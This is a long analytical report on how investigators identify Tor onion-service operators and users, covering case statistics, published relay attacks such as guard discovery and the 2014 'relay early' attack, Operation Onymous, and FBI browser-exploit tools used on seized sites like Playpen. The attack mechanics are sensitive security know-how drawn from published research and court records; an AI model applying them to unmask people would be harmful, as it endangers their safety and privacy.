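| Method | Operators: used (of 16) | Operators: identifying lead | Everyone else: used (of 120) | Everyone else: identifying lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Records of associated accounts | 16 | 1 | 56 | 3 |
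| Undercover work | 16 | 0 | 74 | 6 |
| Metadata, such as IP addresses in logs | 11 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Tracing cryptocurrency | 11 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Physical search | 10 | 0 | 89 | 6 |
| Misconfiguration | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical surveillance | 4 | 0 | 76 | 27 |
| Information from a co-conspirator | 3 | 0 | 26 | 14 |
| Attack on the Tor protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Malware | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

For operators' metadata, this report gives 68.8 per cent where the paper gives 78.8 per cent. No number of cases out of 16 equals 78.8 per cent, and only 11 cases, or 68.8 per cent, fits the study's overall total, so the paper's figure is probably a typing error.

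Account records played a part in every operator case. Tippe and Tippe think this is because the hosting company's files almost always contain something to follow up. But the records were the lead that identified the operator in only one case. Investigators usually needed another clue first, most often a misconfigured server or a revealing log entry, and then used the records to build the case. The Freedom Hosting complaint follows the same order but omits the first clue.

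For everyone else, physical surveillance was the most productive method. Of the 27 leads it produced, 23 came from cases against drug vendors, who have to post their goods. A vendor can leave fingerprints on a package or keep returning to the same post office, and Tor can't prevent either. Another 14 leads came from co-conspirators, as police moved through criminal networks from one arrest to the next.

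The records a market's operator keeps can also expose its users. According to the US Department of Justice, the owner of Incognito Market threatened to publish buyers' and vendors' histories and cryptocurrency addresses unless they paid him. Police who copy a market's server may find the same information.

### Why users' mistakes dominate

Tippe and Tippe conclude that users' mistakes dominate, but they define a mistake broadly. They reason that people could have avoided every method except the attack on the Tor protocol by behaving differently or configuring their software better. Their definition covers a vendor whose partner talked to the police, and visitors to a seized site that infected their browsers. Behaving differently is not always practical, since a drug vendor cannot stop posting parcels without giving up the business.

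The result also depends on the sample, in which drug vendors account for 63 of the 136 cases. Methods that work on people who ship goods therefore weigh heavily in the totals. The operators' results are more relevant to someone running a server, and "mistake" fits them better, since misconfigurations and metadata produced nine of the operators' 13 identifying leads. An ownerless service that ships nothing and employs nobody would avoid physical surveillance and partners who talk, but its server could still be misconfigured.

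All three protocol cases go back to one attack in 2014, which also exposed Silk Road 2.0.

### Failed investigations and undisclosed methods

The study takes its cases from press releases, so it cannot show what share of operators the police identify. It included no acquittals. Tippe and Tippe also believe that operators are over-represented, because cases against operators attract publicity and more investigative resources.

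A more serious problem for the finding that attacks on Tor are rare is that police who had a reliable way to trace onion services would have good reason to keep it out of court papers. Tippe and Tippe take the 48 dropped cases as a sign that agencies wanted to protect some of their methods. In three of the four large operations in the sample, documents were sealed at first, and courts released them only after pressure from defendants and the public.

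A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for operators. Only one of the 48 dropped cases involved an operator. For the 16 operator cases that remained, the documents supplied 13 identifying leads, so if each lead belongs to a different case, three cases have none. If attacks on the Tor protocol solved those three and the dropped case, such attacks would account for five of 17 operator cases instead of one of 16, but misconfigurations and metadata would still account for nine.

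That test assumes that the published leads are true, which is harder to check. Where documents were vague, the reviewers adopted an explanation if it was the only plausible one. They would therefore have counted a false account as a misconfiguration if it sounded like an ordinary configuration error. The dispute over Silk Road shows that a court may never examine such an account, even when the defence challenges it.

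About 78 per cent of the 136 cases ended in a plea agreement, which usually spares prosecutors from defending their methods at trial. The share among operators was 31 per cent. Defendants raised technical objections in about 12 per cent of all cases, and the courts granted none of their motions. The study is good evidence that ordinary mistakes are enough to catch many operators, but much weaker evidence that police have no better method in reserve.

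### AlphaBay, Hansa and later markets

The 2017 seizures of AlphaBay and Hansa, two large drug markets, illustrate both the careless operator and the unexplained lead. US prosecutors wrote in a forfeiture complaint that AlphaBay's welcome emails to new users in 2014 had included its founder's personal email address in their headers. The address led to Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Thailand. When Thai police arrested him in July 2017, his laptop was open, unencrypted and logged in to AlphaBay as its administrator. It also held the passwords to the market's servers, so police did not have to break into them as they had with Marques's server.

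Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that it had passed a lead on the Hansa market to Dutch police in 2016 with help from Bitdefender, a security company, but it did not explain what the lead was. It said that further inquiries had located the market's servers in the Netherlands. Dutch police secretly took over the market in June 2017 and ran it for about a month.

Official accounts of more recent seizures are similarly brief. Police closed Archetyp Market in June 2025, when it had operated for more than five years and had over 600,000 users, according to *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025). Police arrested eight people, including the market's administrator, a German living in Spain. Dutch police found and disabled its servers in a data centre in the Netherlands, according to CryptoSlate's *US DOJ, Europol seize world’s largest dark web drug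 market*.

The authorities attributed the operation's success to years of tracing financial flows, analysing digital evidence and mapping the platform's technical architecture, according to Drink and Drugs News in *‘Longest standing’ dark web drug market shut down by police*. It is unclear from this statement which of these led to the data centre. Archetyp accepted only Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to conceal who pays whom, so investigators may have followed the money after someone exchanged it for another currency, or found payments for the servers.

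The German-language market Crimenetwork had more than 100,000 users when German and Dutch police closed it in December 2024 and arrested an administrator, heise online reported in *Underground marketplace*. German investigators say that within days another man had built new infrastructure and was reviving the market under the same name. Police have since shut down that version and arrested a 35-year-old suspect on Mallorca, according to osna.fm's *Authorities Shut Down Major Darknet Crime Marketplace, Arrest Suspect on Mallorca*.

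## Hostile relays and Operation Onymous

All three cases in Tippe and Tippe's sample that involved an attack on the Tor protocol stem from one attack in 2014 by people who ran relays. Anyone can volunteer a relay, and researchers had shown in 2006 how a volunteer could use one to find a server.

### Locating a server with one relay

In Tor's early years, a server running an onion service could pick a different first relay for every circuit. *Locating Hidden Servers* (Øverlier and Syverson, 2006) described how a visitor could exploit this. Each time a visitor connects, the server has to build a circuit to the rendezvous point. A visitor who also runs a relay can keep connecting until the server chooses that relay as the first on a circuit. The relay then exchanges data directly with the server's real IP address.

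The attacker still has to identify the right circuit among the hundreds the relay carries. Øverlier and Syverson controlled both the visitor's computer and the relay, so they knew when the visitor had sent and received data. They compared those times with the traffic on every circuit through their relay. A match meant that the relay was somewhere on the server's half of the connection. To find out where, they checked the IP addresses on either side of the relay in that circuit against Tor's public list of relays. An address that wasn't on the list had to belong to the server or to something directly in front of it, such as a firewall.

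They tested the method on the live Tor network, which then had about 250 relays. Their targets were two onion services they ran themselves, one in Europe and one in the United States. In four runs, they found the server's address in 3 to 28 minutes. To make their relay more likely to be selected, they had it report more uptime and bandwidth than it had, which Tor did not yet check.

A server that is also a relay is harder to identify, because its address is on the public list of relays. Øverlier and Syverson dealt with this by counting how often each address appeared next to the attacker's relay. The server is at the start of every circuit it builds, while the other relays change, so its address should appear far more often than any other. In the four runs, one address accounted for 46 to 71 per cent of the matches and the runner-up for at most 7 per cent. They estimated that an hour or two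 of connecting would be enough to identify the server.

In January 2006, the Tor developer Roger Dingledine, who posts as "arma", warned operators in *Tor security advisory* that anyone with a fast relay and some basic statistics could find a service in minutes to hours. Operators could upgrade to a test version of Tor, choose a few entry relays by hand, or switch their services off until the next stable release.

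### The arithmetic of guards

Dummy traffic would not have stopped the attack, because the hostile relay can delay the data passing through it to create a timing pattern, which the visitor's computer can look for at the other end. Øverlier and Syverson recommended that the server keep the same few first relays, called guards, instead of choosing new ones, so that repeated connections give the attacker no more chances than a single connection. Other researchers had already proposed this simpler remedy for anonymity networks in general. Lee and colleagues credit the 2006 attack with the widespread adoption of guards. A year later, *flooding attacks to discover hidden services* (Syverson, 2007) described Tor's users and hidden servers as much less vulnerable.

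A short calculation shows how much guards help. Suppose the attacker's relays supply a share *f* of the network's guard capacity. Tor chooses guards at random, favouring relays with more bandwidth, so each choice falls on the attacker with probability *f* and misses with probability 1 − *f*. If the service makes *k* choices, the probability that at least one of them falls on the attacker is:

`1 − (1 − f)^k`

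Without guards, every connection adds one to *k*. An attacker with 1 per cent of the capacity who connects 500 times has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding. If the service has three fixed guards, the 500 connections involve only three choices, and the chance drops to 3 per cent.

Guards expire, however, and each replacement gives a hostile relay another chance of being chosen. In 2013, a service used three guards and replaced each after 30 to 60 days. For *Trawling for Tor Hidden Services*, Biryukov, Pustogarov and Weinmann ran a relay on a server rented for €45 a month, and it received about 0.6 per cent of guard choices. They estimated that 23 such servers would receive 13.8 per cent and have a better than 90 per cent chance of locating a long-running service within eight months, at a cost of €8,280.

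The formula gives a similar result. If a guard lasts 45 days on average, a service with three of them makes about 18 guard choices in eight months. The table compares this with a service that keeps a single guard for 120 days, the lifetime the Tor Project now suggests.

| Attacker's share of guard capacity | First three guards | Eight months, three guards for 45 days each (18 choices) | Eight months, one guard for 120 days (2 choices) |
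|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6% (one rented server in 2012) | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 6.4% (the hostile relays of 2014) | 18% | 70% | 12% |
| 13.8% (23 rented servers) | 36% | 93% | 26% |

If a service used one guard for 120 days at a time, the 23 servers would need about five years to reach 90 per cent. An attacker can still wait that long if the service stays up. This matters for an ownerless service that nobody intends to close, because its *k* grows for as long as it runs.

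Longer guard lifetimes also have drawbacks. A service that has chosen a hostile guard keeps it for longer, and an investigator who has identified an honest guard has more time to seize it, monitor its connection or get a court order for its provider's records. It is much easier to identify a service's guard than to become one. When Øverlier and Syverson repeated their attack on a server with three fixed guards, their relay never got the first position, but it did get the second, next to the guards, and they identified all three within a few hours. They suggested adding further layers of fixed relays behind the guards, which Tor's developers eventually adopted as vanguards.

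### Directory relays that listed every service

Biryukov and colleagues also showed that an attacker could look for all onion services at once. They exploited the flaw in version 2 that let directory relay operators collect onion addresses from descriptors. Each service sent its descriptor to six directory relays, and the set of relays changed every day, so someone running a few of them would slowly collect more addresses.

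Two weaknesses made it possible to do this quickly. Tor listed no more than two relays per IP address, to keep anyone from flooding the network. But it also kept track of the unlisted relays, which could build up enough uptime to qualify as directories while unlisted. When a listed relay went offline, an unlisted one took its place immediately. Biryukov and colleagues ran large numbers of relays on 58 rented cloud servers and rotated them through the list over a day. They collected 39,824 onion addresses for $57. CARONTE's developers later used this nearly complete list to estimate how many services their own scan had missed.

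The second weakness let an attacker choose which service to target, because a service's directory relays depended on its address, the date and the relays' own keys, all of which were predictable. In a few minutes of computing, an attacker could generate a key that would make their relay one of the six responsible for a given service on a given day. An attacker who took all six positions could make the service unreachable. The researchers took only one position for each of three services, including Silk Road and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and counted requests. On four days in November, their relay received between 15,185 and 19,284 requests a day for Silk Road's descriptor.

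An attacker with a list of onion addresses can use it to locate servers if he also runs a guard. He connects to each service on the list through a rendezvous point he controls, which sends back 50 empty cells, the fixed-size units in which Tor transmits data, and closes the circuit. The server silently discards the empty cells. If the attacker's relay is the service's guard, exactly 3 cells pass through it in one direction and 53 in the other just before the circuit closes. Biryukov and colleagues found no such pattern in 748,846 ordinary circuits, so a false match would be very rare.

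The researchers tried this only on their own service. Based on the number of services then running, they estimated that more than 450 had chosen their single €45 relay as a guard. Someone looking for any illegal service can start with those that have already chosen a hostile guard, rather than waiting for one particular market to do so.

Version 3 closed both routes by encrypting the descriptors and making a service's directory relays unpredictable. Biryukov and colleagues had recommended similar changes, but they saw no way to eliminate the risk that a service would pick a hostile guard.

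### Forcing a service to choose again

An attacker can try to disable guards instead of waiting for them to expire. *The Sniper Attack* (Jansen, Tschorsch and colleagues, 2014) described a flaw that made this possible with few resources. A user could request large downloads through a relay, then stop collecting the data while still signalling that it had arrived. The data piled up in the relay's memory until the operating system shut Tor down.

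To locate a service, the attacker identified its guards with Biryukov and colleagues' method, disabled them, and checked whether one of the replacements was his own relay. If not, he started again. Tor chose new guards when fewer than two of the service's three guards responded, so each round added about two choices to *k*.

Jansen and colleagues used simulations to estimate the time needed, without attacking the live network. An attacker whose relay had a 5.4 per cent chance of selection had to disable 18.5 guards on average. This took about 4 hours if every guard had 1 GiB of free memory and 30 hours if each had 8 GiB. If the relay's chance of selection was about 0.5 per cent, the attacker had to disable 132 guards, which took between 46 and 278 hours. Waiting for guards to expire instead would have taken months or years.

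The researchers told the Tor Project about the flaw in February 2013, and Tor's developers fixed it before the paper was presented a year later. The Tor Project's *New Tor Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* (2014) explains that relays short of memory now close the circuit whose data has waited longest. The fix protected relays from this attack, but a service would still replace its guards if someone disabled them in another way. Jansen and colleagues therefore proposed that a service stop building circuits when its new guards keep failing, which would keep it hidden but make it unreachable. This trade-off is reasonable if an operator can investigate and restart the service, but it is a poor one for an ownerless service because nobody is there to do that.

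### The "relay early" attack

On 4 July 2014, Tor's developers found a group of relays that were attacking the network's users. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014) dates the relays' arrival to 30 January. The group had about 115 relays in two blocks of IP addresses and made up about 6.4 per cent of Tor's guard capacity. An automated scanner had reported the relays when they joined, but the developers had decided the group was too small to matter.

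The attack needed one hostile relay as a directory relay and another as the server's guard, and the attackers' relays were stable enough to serve in both positions. When a server uploaded its descriptor to a hostile directory relay, the attackers learned its onion address but not its IP address, which was visible to the server's guard. The guard could not see the onion address, so the attackers needed a way to send it there from the directory relay, along a circuit that also included other people's relays.

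The hostile relays signalled to each other through cell headers. Relays encrypt the contents of a cell in layers, but each relay on the circuit can read a short command in the header. Two of these commands, "relay" and "relay early", mark a cell as travelling along the whole circuit. Tor's developers had introduced the second in 2008 to keep people from building very long circuits. Tor restricted "relay early" cells travelling away from the user but not those travelling towards the user, which no honest relay sent. The hostile directory relay encoded the onion address as a sequence of the two commands and sent it back down the circuit. If the guard was hostile too, it read the address and matched it with the IP address at the other end of its connection.

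This located servers without anyone connecting to them or knowing beforehand that they existed. It also identified people who requested a descriptor, although the attackers probably couldn't tell whether those people then opened the site.

The formula for guards gives a rough idea of how many services were exposed. A service already running when the relays arrived would have replaced its guards about ten times in the following five months. With a 6.4 per cent chance each time, the probability of picking at least one hostile guard is about 48 per cent. The true figure must be lower, because new relays cannot become guards immediately. The service also had to use a hostile directory relay while it had the hostile guard, but this condition was easier to meet because the service changed directories every day.

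The attackers encoded the onion address itself in the headers instead of a code that only they could interpret. Any other guard operator who looked at the headers could have read it, and so could an intelligence agency that had recorded the traffic and later broke the encryption between relays. For this reason, arma called the attack irresponsible if it was a research project.

Tor's developers removed the relays and released an update that stopped relays from passing on "relay early" cells in the wrong direction and made users' software warn them if it received one. They also prepared to move everyone from three guards to one, which gives hostile relays fewer chances to be chosen, and advised operators to consider moving their services to a new location. These measures did not prevent traffic confirmation in general. Even without the header trick, arma wrote, the attackers could probably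 have got the same result by matching the timing and volume of traffic at their relays.

### Carnegie Mellon and the Silk Road 2.0 cases

The developers had started looking for the attack because researchers had planned a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about identifying Tor users. The talk was cancelled. The researchers gave the Tor developers a few hints about "relay early" cells but later stopped answering emails. In the advisory, arma thought the researchers were likely behind the attack, but could not confirm it. Suspicion fell on CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

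A court document later confirmed part of this. Brian Farrell faced drug conspiracy charges as an alleged administrator of Silk Road 2.0, which opened within three months of the first Silk Road's closure. His lawyers asked for more information on how the government had obtained his IP address. Judge Richard Jones wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (2016) that the institute had identified the address while operating computers on the Tor network for research funded by the US Defense Department. Law enforcement had then obtained the address with a subpoena.

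The Tor Project alleged in November 2015 that the FBI paid the university at least $1 million to attack Tor's users. SecurityWeek treated the order as a correction because it identifies the Defense Department as the source of the research funding. The order also refers to contracts involving the Justice Department, without describing them. It doesn't support the allegation that the FBI paid the university, but it doesn't fully rule it out.

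Jones denied the request. He reasoned that Tor users have to give their IP addresses to strangers who run relays, and so cannot reasonably expect those addresses to stay private. He concluded that collecting Farrell's address was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and that further details of the method were not material to Farrell's defence. The order concerns a staff member's address, and Jones did not have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to a server's. It would seem to, because a server also gives its address to a volunteer when it connects to a guard.

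The order does not mention "relay early" cells. The evidence that the institute's research was the attack consists of the cancelled talk, the researchers' hints and the dates. According to The Verge Today's *FBI found Silk Road 2 Tor anonymity hack*, court papers in the Silk Road 2.0 investigation describe a source that provided "reliable IP addresses" for onion services between January and July 2014. The information led investigators to the market's servers and to 78 people who used the site. The hostile relays were on the network from 30 January to 4 July, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if someone else had run a second attack with the same capabilities over the same months.

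The FBI found Silk Road 2.0's server within that period. Krebs on Security (2014) quotes the criminal complaint against the market's alleged operator, Blake Benthall, which dates the discovery to May 2014 and places the server in an unnamed foreign country. Police there copied it around 30 May. The market went offline during the copying and its users complained on its forum, which confirmed that the FBI had the right server. Investigators had used the same check on Freedom Hosting a year earlier. The complaint does not explain how the FBI found the server, as Techdirt's *Guy Accused Of Operating Silk Road 2.0 Arrested In SF* (2014) noted.

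Two other pieces of evidence in the case do not explain how the FBI found the server. An undercover agent had joined the market's support staff and could read its internal forums. That access provided valuable evidence of how the market worked and who ran it, but the quoted part of the complaint does not credit the agent with finding the server. The complaint also connects the server's registration to an email address in Benthall's own name, but the FBI had to know which company to ask before it could get that record. The email address can therefore explain only how the FBI identified Benthall after it had found the server.

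### Operation Onymous

Police arrested Benthall on 5 November 2014. The next day, US and European authorities seized many onion services in Operation Onymous. The U.S. Department of Justice's *More than 400 .Onion Addresses, Including Dozens of 'Dark Market' Sites, Targeted* (2014) credited law enforcement agencies from about 16 other countries. It listed drug markets such as Pandora, Hydra and Cloud Nine, and sites offering guns, forged passports and counterfeit money.

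The first announcements made the operation seem much larger than it was. Europol reported 410 onion services, but that number counted addresses, and one site can have many. Afilipoaie and Shortis (2015), in *Operation Onymous*, put the total at 267 addresses belonging to 27 sites. They also cite Cubrilovic, the critic of the FBI's Silk Road account, who examined the seized addresses and classified 153 of them as clones, phishing pages or scams. Some imitated well-known markets to steal users' passwords. In several cases, the authorities announced that they had seized a site when they had seized only a clone, and the original stayed online.

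Police also made 17 arrests and seized about $1 million in bitcoin. It was unclear how many of those arrested ran sites and how many only sold goods on them.

The seized services had been hosted by at least two companies. According to SecurityWeek's *Operation Against Tor Dark Markets Raises Security Concerns*, the Bulgarian security agency said that 129 of them had been with one Bulgarian company. That is 31 or 48 per cent of all the addresses, depending on which total is right. Doxbin, a site that published people's personal information, had been with Hetzner in Germany. Its operator, who was not among those arrested, contacted Tor's developers to help them find out what had happened.

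The Tor Project's *Thoughts and Concerns about Operation Onymous*, published within days, said the developers did not know how police had found the services either. The operator of a seized service had sent them information that might point to an attack on the network itself. They did not name the service or give details, but it was probably Doxbin. Volunteers had also reported losing at least four relays to the authorities, three of them run by the group Torservers.net.

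### Weighing the explanations

There is strong support for the claim that a relay attack located Silk Road 2.0, but that it also located the other 26 sites is an inference. The hostile relays collected addresses indiscriminately, so whoever ran them would have located other services too. The odd selection of sites also fits a relay attack, which finds only the services that happened to pick a hostile guard, whatever their size. Police choosing the most important targets probably would not have seized dozens of worthless clones while leaving Agora and Evolution, two of the largest drug markets, online.

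Cubrilovic explained the same selection differently, arguing that police had gone to hosting companies and taken every onion service on the servers they found. The 129 services in Bulgaria support his explanation, and it was already clear from the Freedom Hosting case that many sites can disappear with one machine. But police still needed a reason to look at that company and those servers. Both theories could be true, since the relay attack could have located one service on a machine and seizing the machine would have brought in the rest. Doxbin had a German host, so a raid on the Bulgarian company alone cannot account for the whole operation.

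Ordinary leaks could also have produced a list of this length. In roughly the same period, CARONTE located 51 services whose operators apparently wanted to hide, using only such leaks. The Tor Project considered operator mistakes the most obvious explanation, and said that many of the seized sites were probably hastily written shops with exploitable bugs. It also mentioned research on identifying Bitcoin users who connect through Tor, in case some of the sites ran Bitcoin software. Nobody has published evidence that police used any of these methods on a particular Onymous site other than Silk Road 2.0, where the complaint describes the operator's mistakes.

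The services may also have been located by flooding them with traffic. On 9 November, the Tor Project updated its post to explain that an attacker could disable a service's guards until the service chose a hostile one. Jansen and colleagues had described this method, although their way of crashing relays no longer worked on updated machines. The project also warned operators that services with little processing power or memory might be easier to locate by flooding. Such an attack might leave traces in a service's logs, and the seized service's operator could have noticed these. Without those logs, it is hard to tell an attempt to locate a server from an ordinary attempt to knock it offline.

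The missing relays are weaker evidence than they first appear. Tor's developers had removed the relays behind the "relay early" attack four months earlier, so the machines that volunteers lost in November were different ones. Police might have wanted these machines because they served as guards for services still being located, but a reply under the Tor Project's post pointed out that relays do not normally record who has used them. Police may also have taken the machines by mistake or for an unrelated investigation.

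Troels Oerting, who led Europol's cybercrime centre, declined to explain the method "because we want to do it again and again and again", as Afilipoaie and Shortis quote him. His remark is weak evidence of which method was used, because he was speaking to reporters on the day of a large operation and had good reason to make criminals nervous. Taken literally, it counts against the "relay early" attack, which had stopped working in July, and fits leaks, hosting records and undercover work much better.

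Finding a server did not always lead to the person behind it. Someone claiming to be Cloud Nine's administrator wrote on Reddit afterwards that he could no longer reach the site but still had all its users' bitcoins. He said he would refund the users once he had built a new market.

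## Seized sites used to identify their visitors

Police who have found an onion service's server can close the site, as they did in Operation Onymous, or keep it running to identify its visitors. If they close it, the visitors usually stay anonymous. An ordinary website's logs list its visitors' IP addresses, but an onion service's web server receives every request from the Tor program running alongside it, so its logs don't include those addresses.

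### The same address under new control

Police who seize or copy a server normally get the service's private key with it, so they can run the site under the same onion address on their own computer. Tor Browser accepts that computer's descriptors just as it accepted the original server's. According to *United States v. Taylor* (Newsom, 2019), an appeals court ruling on the operation, the FBI moved Playpen, the abuse site it seized in 2015, from North Carolina to a government server in Newington, Virginia. The onion address stayed the same.

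Because Tor hides the server's IP address, visitors cannot tell from the connection that the machine is new or that someone else controls it. They may notice an interruption while the police copy the server, but sites also go offline for innocent reasons. An operator who is still free could warn visitors some other way, but an ownerless service has nobody to do that.

### How a seized page identifies a visitor

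Seizing a site doesn't reveal its visitors' IP addresses, so the police have to make the visitors' computers send them. The FBI calls the software for this a network investigative technique (NIT), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) considers a euphemism for malware. According to Motherboard, US investigators have used such tools since at least 2002, at first by sending them to individual suspects. After seizing a site, they can deliver the software in the pages that visitors open.

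EFF divides the Playpen NIT into three parts. A generator on the server creates a unique number for each delivery. An exploit uses a flaw in the visitor's browser to run code that a web page could not normally run. A payload then collects information about the computer and sends it to the police over the ordinary internet instead of Tor. This message carries the computer's real IP address, so the police do not have to trace anything through Tor's relays. The unique number connects the address to a username on the site.

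Investigators then use an internet provider's records to trace the IP address to a subscriber, and can ask for a warrant to search the subscriber's home. The software also reported the computer's name and its MAC address, a number that identifies its network hardware. One Playpen visitor's computer was named "RyansComputer", and the provider's records led to James Ryan Taylor in Birmingham, Alabama. UMass' *Network Investigative Techniques*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that a match between the reported MAC address and a seized computer shows that the visit came from that machine and not from a stranger using the same internet connection.

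In Operation Torpedo, which began in 2011, the FBI placed a network investigative technique (NIT) on three onion services that hosted abuse images. The NIT used Flash, then a common browser add-on, to contact an FBI server outside Tor. Motherboard reports that the NIT identified at least 25 visitors in the United States within two weeks.

### Freedom Hosting's visitors

The FBI used a NIT on many more sites in 2013, after taking over Freedom Hosting. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Search Warrant* (2016), which an agent wrote in 2013 and the court released three years later, requested permission to use one on visitors to 23 abuse sites. The sites would keep running for a limited period at a government facility in Maryland. A US search warrant requires probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. To show this, the agent argued that reaching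 one of these sites took so many deliberate steps that anyone who did so had almost certainly come for the images.

Researchers found the code in early August. An analyst quoted by Krebs on Security (2013) said it checked whether the visitor was using Firefox 17, the version Tor Browser was based on at the time. If so, it sent a unique identifier to a server outside Tor, which could then match the visit with a real IP address. Softpedia reported that the code also collected MAC addresses and the names of Windows computers, and that the receiving server was in Northern Virginia. Because the code installed nothing else, another researcher suspected a police agency rather than criminals.

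Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had already fixed the flaw. According to EDRi, the flaw had been public since 25 June, so up-to-date users had been safe for about six weeks. But Tor Browser did not yet update itself, and the code worked against people who had not installed the new version.

The FBI did not publicly admit its control of Freedom Hosting until September 2013, when agent Brooke Donahue testified in Ireland, according to *FBI admitted attack against the Freedom Hosting* (Paganini, 2013). The details of the plan became public in 2016, when the American Civil Liberties Union obtained the court papers, according to *FBI Had Approval to Run 23 Child Porn Sites In Sting* (Morris, 2016).

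Those papers also covered TorMail, an email service on Freedom Hosting. People used TorMail for all kinds of correspondence, so visiting it was not evidence of a crime, and the FBI had therefore asked to use the NIT only on people who logged in to one of more than 300 listed accounts. But a former user told Motherboard that the code appeared before anyone could log in, and Wired had reported in 2013 that every visitor got an error page containing it. If they are right, the FBI could not have limited the code to the listed accounts. An FBI spokesperson replied that the agency does not exceed the scope of its warrants, but did not explain the error page.

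### Two weeks of Playpen

The FBI ran Playpen from 20 February to 4 March 2015. Torruella (2017), in *United States v. Levin*, describes the warrant for the NIT, which a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Virginia signed on the first of those days. It covered the computer of "any user or administrator" who logged in with a username and password, and it let the FBI collect seven items:

- the computer's real IP address, with the date and time
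- the unique identifier
- the type and version of the operating system
- whether the computer had already received the NIT
- the computer's name
- the username active on the operating system
- the MAC address

On the same day, the FBI also applied for a wiretap order to monitor private messages and chats on the site.

The number of computers the NIT reached is unclear. An early criminal complaint gave about 1,300 IP addresses. Motherboard later reported at least 4,000 computers around the world, and a defence lawyer said they were in more than 120 countries. The site had averaged about 11,000 unique visitors a week, so even the higher figure is probably well under half of its visitors. One reason may be that the FBI was more selective than the warrant required. The UMass notes quote an article by the researchers Hennessey and Weaver, which says the FBI used the NIT on users who logged in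 and opened particular pages with illegal material.

The FBI has not disclosed which browser flaw it used. The UMass notes call it a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's developers, but an ACLU technologist told Motherboard that no public information showed whether it was one.

By May 2017, the FBI attributed as many as 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad to the investigation, Gizmodo reported. Europol's worldwide total was slightly lower, at 870, including 368 arrests or convictions in Europe, according to Global News. Law&Crime reported that US authorities had prosecuted 25 producers of abuse images and 51 people who had abused children themselves. They had also identified or rescued 55 American children, and another 296 children had been identified or rescued abroad.

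### Could one magistrate authorise searches everywhere?

Alex Levin, a Playpen user in Norwood, Massachusetts, was one of the first defendants to get the evidence against him thrown out. The FBI had traced his IP address to his home, and a search in August 2015 found eight media files that allegedly contained abuse images. In May 2016, a trial judge in Massachusetts ruled that the magistrate in Virginia had lacked the power to authorise a search of Levin's computer.

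The objection was based on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which in 2015 generally limited magistrates to authorising searches within their own districts. Playpen's server was in the issuing magistrate's district, but most visitors' computers were not. More than 40 trial courts held hearings on the warrant, according to the Eighth Circuit, an appeals court that later ruled on it. *Darknets on the Edge of Town*, a 2016 survey by the defence lawyer Iacopino, reports that some judges excluded the evidence, some found a violation but admitted the evidence anyway, and some upheld the warrant.

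Judges who upheld the warrant mostly relied on an exception for tracking devices. A magistrate may let the police attach a tracker to a car in her district and follow the car elsewhere. Prosecutors argued that Playpen's users had made a virtual trip to Virginia and picked up the NIT there. Newsom rejected this comparison. A tracker reports where something is but not whose it is, while the NIT sent identifying details once and did not follow anyone's movements. Agents had also installed the NIT on computers in people's homes, outside the magistrate's district. The FBI also had not applied for a tracking warrant.

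The appeals courts nevertheless let prosecutors use the evidence. US courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and under the good-faith exception they usually admit it if the officers reasonably believed that their warrant was valid. In Levin's case, Torruella applied this exception without deciding whether the search had been unlawful. He wrote that any mistake was the magistrate's, not the agents'.

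In Werdene, a Pennsylvania case, the appeals court went further, holding that the warrant was void from the start and that the search had violated the Fourth Amendment, but it still applied the good-faith exception, so the result was the same. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Cronan and Taddei, 2018) cited both rulings in urging the Supreme Court not to take up another Playpen defendant's appeal. By August 2019, eleven federal appeals courts, most recently Newsom's, had considered the warrant, and all had refused to exclude the evidence.

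Judge Tjoflat dissented from part of Newsom's ruling because he did not believe the FBI had acted in good faith. The application form stated that the property to be searched was in the Eastern District of Virginia. The agent wrote that the computers could be anywhere only on page 29 of a 31-page affidavit. Torruella had described the legal question as new, but Tjoflat pointed out that a magistrate in Texas had refused a similar FBI request in 2013, objecting that the FBI's reasoning would let agents "roam the world in search of a container of contraband". Justice Department officials then asked for a change to Rule 41. In December 2014, two months before the Playpen warrant, they cited an investigation of an abuse site on Tor as an example.

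Newsom replied that the officers had disclosed what they meant to do, though not clearly, and that it was speculation to assume they knew what senior officials were discussing. The history Tjoflat recounted undermines Torruella's claim that no earlier decision addressed the issue. It is weaker evidence of an intent to deceive, because the affidavit included the words "wherever located".

The Playpen rulings are also hard to reconcile with the order in Brian Farrell's Silk Road 2.0 case, where the judge held that Tor users cannot reasonably expect to keep their IP addresses private. Newsom wrote that Tor users do have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their online movements, and both sides in the case before him accepted that using the NIT was a search. EFF suggests that the cases can be distinguished because Farrell's address came from someone else's relays, while the FBI took Playpen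 users' addresses from the users' own computers.

### The 2016 change to Rule 41

The amendment the Justice Department had sought took effect on 1 December 2016. A magistrate in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can now authorise a remote search of a computer in another district if the computer's location "has been concealed through technological means". The wording covers visitors' computers and seems to cover an onion service's server too, so US agents could use it to ask for permission to break into a server they have not yet found.

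The amendment settles which judge can sign a warrant like Playpen's, but not whether one warrant should cover thousands of computers. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched, and EFF argues that this requirement is meant to prevent such sweeping searches. Torruella answered that the warrant left agents no choice about whom to search, since it covered only people who logged in to one site. But he was explaining why agents could reasonably trust the warrant, and did not formally decide whether it was specific enough.

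The defendants in these appeals were all in the United States, so the courts did not have to decide whether a US magistrate could authorise searches abroad. Motherboard found that the NIT had also reached computers in Greece and Chile.

### The case prosecutors dropped

Lawyers for Jay Michaud, a school employee in Vancouver, Washington, asked to see the NIT's code. Prosecutors gave them part of it and records of the data it had sent, but not the exploit. After a hearing with the prosecutors alone, the judge accepted that disclosing the exploit was too risky, even to defence experts under a secrecy order. But he thought Michaud could not defend himself properly without it, so he excluded the evidence.

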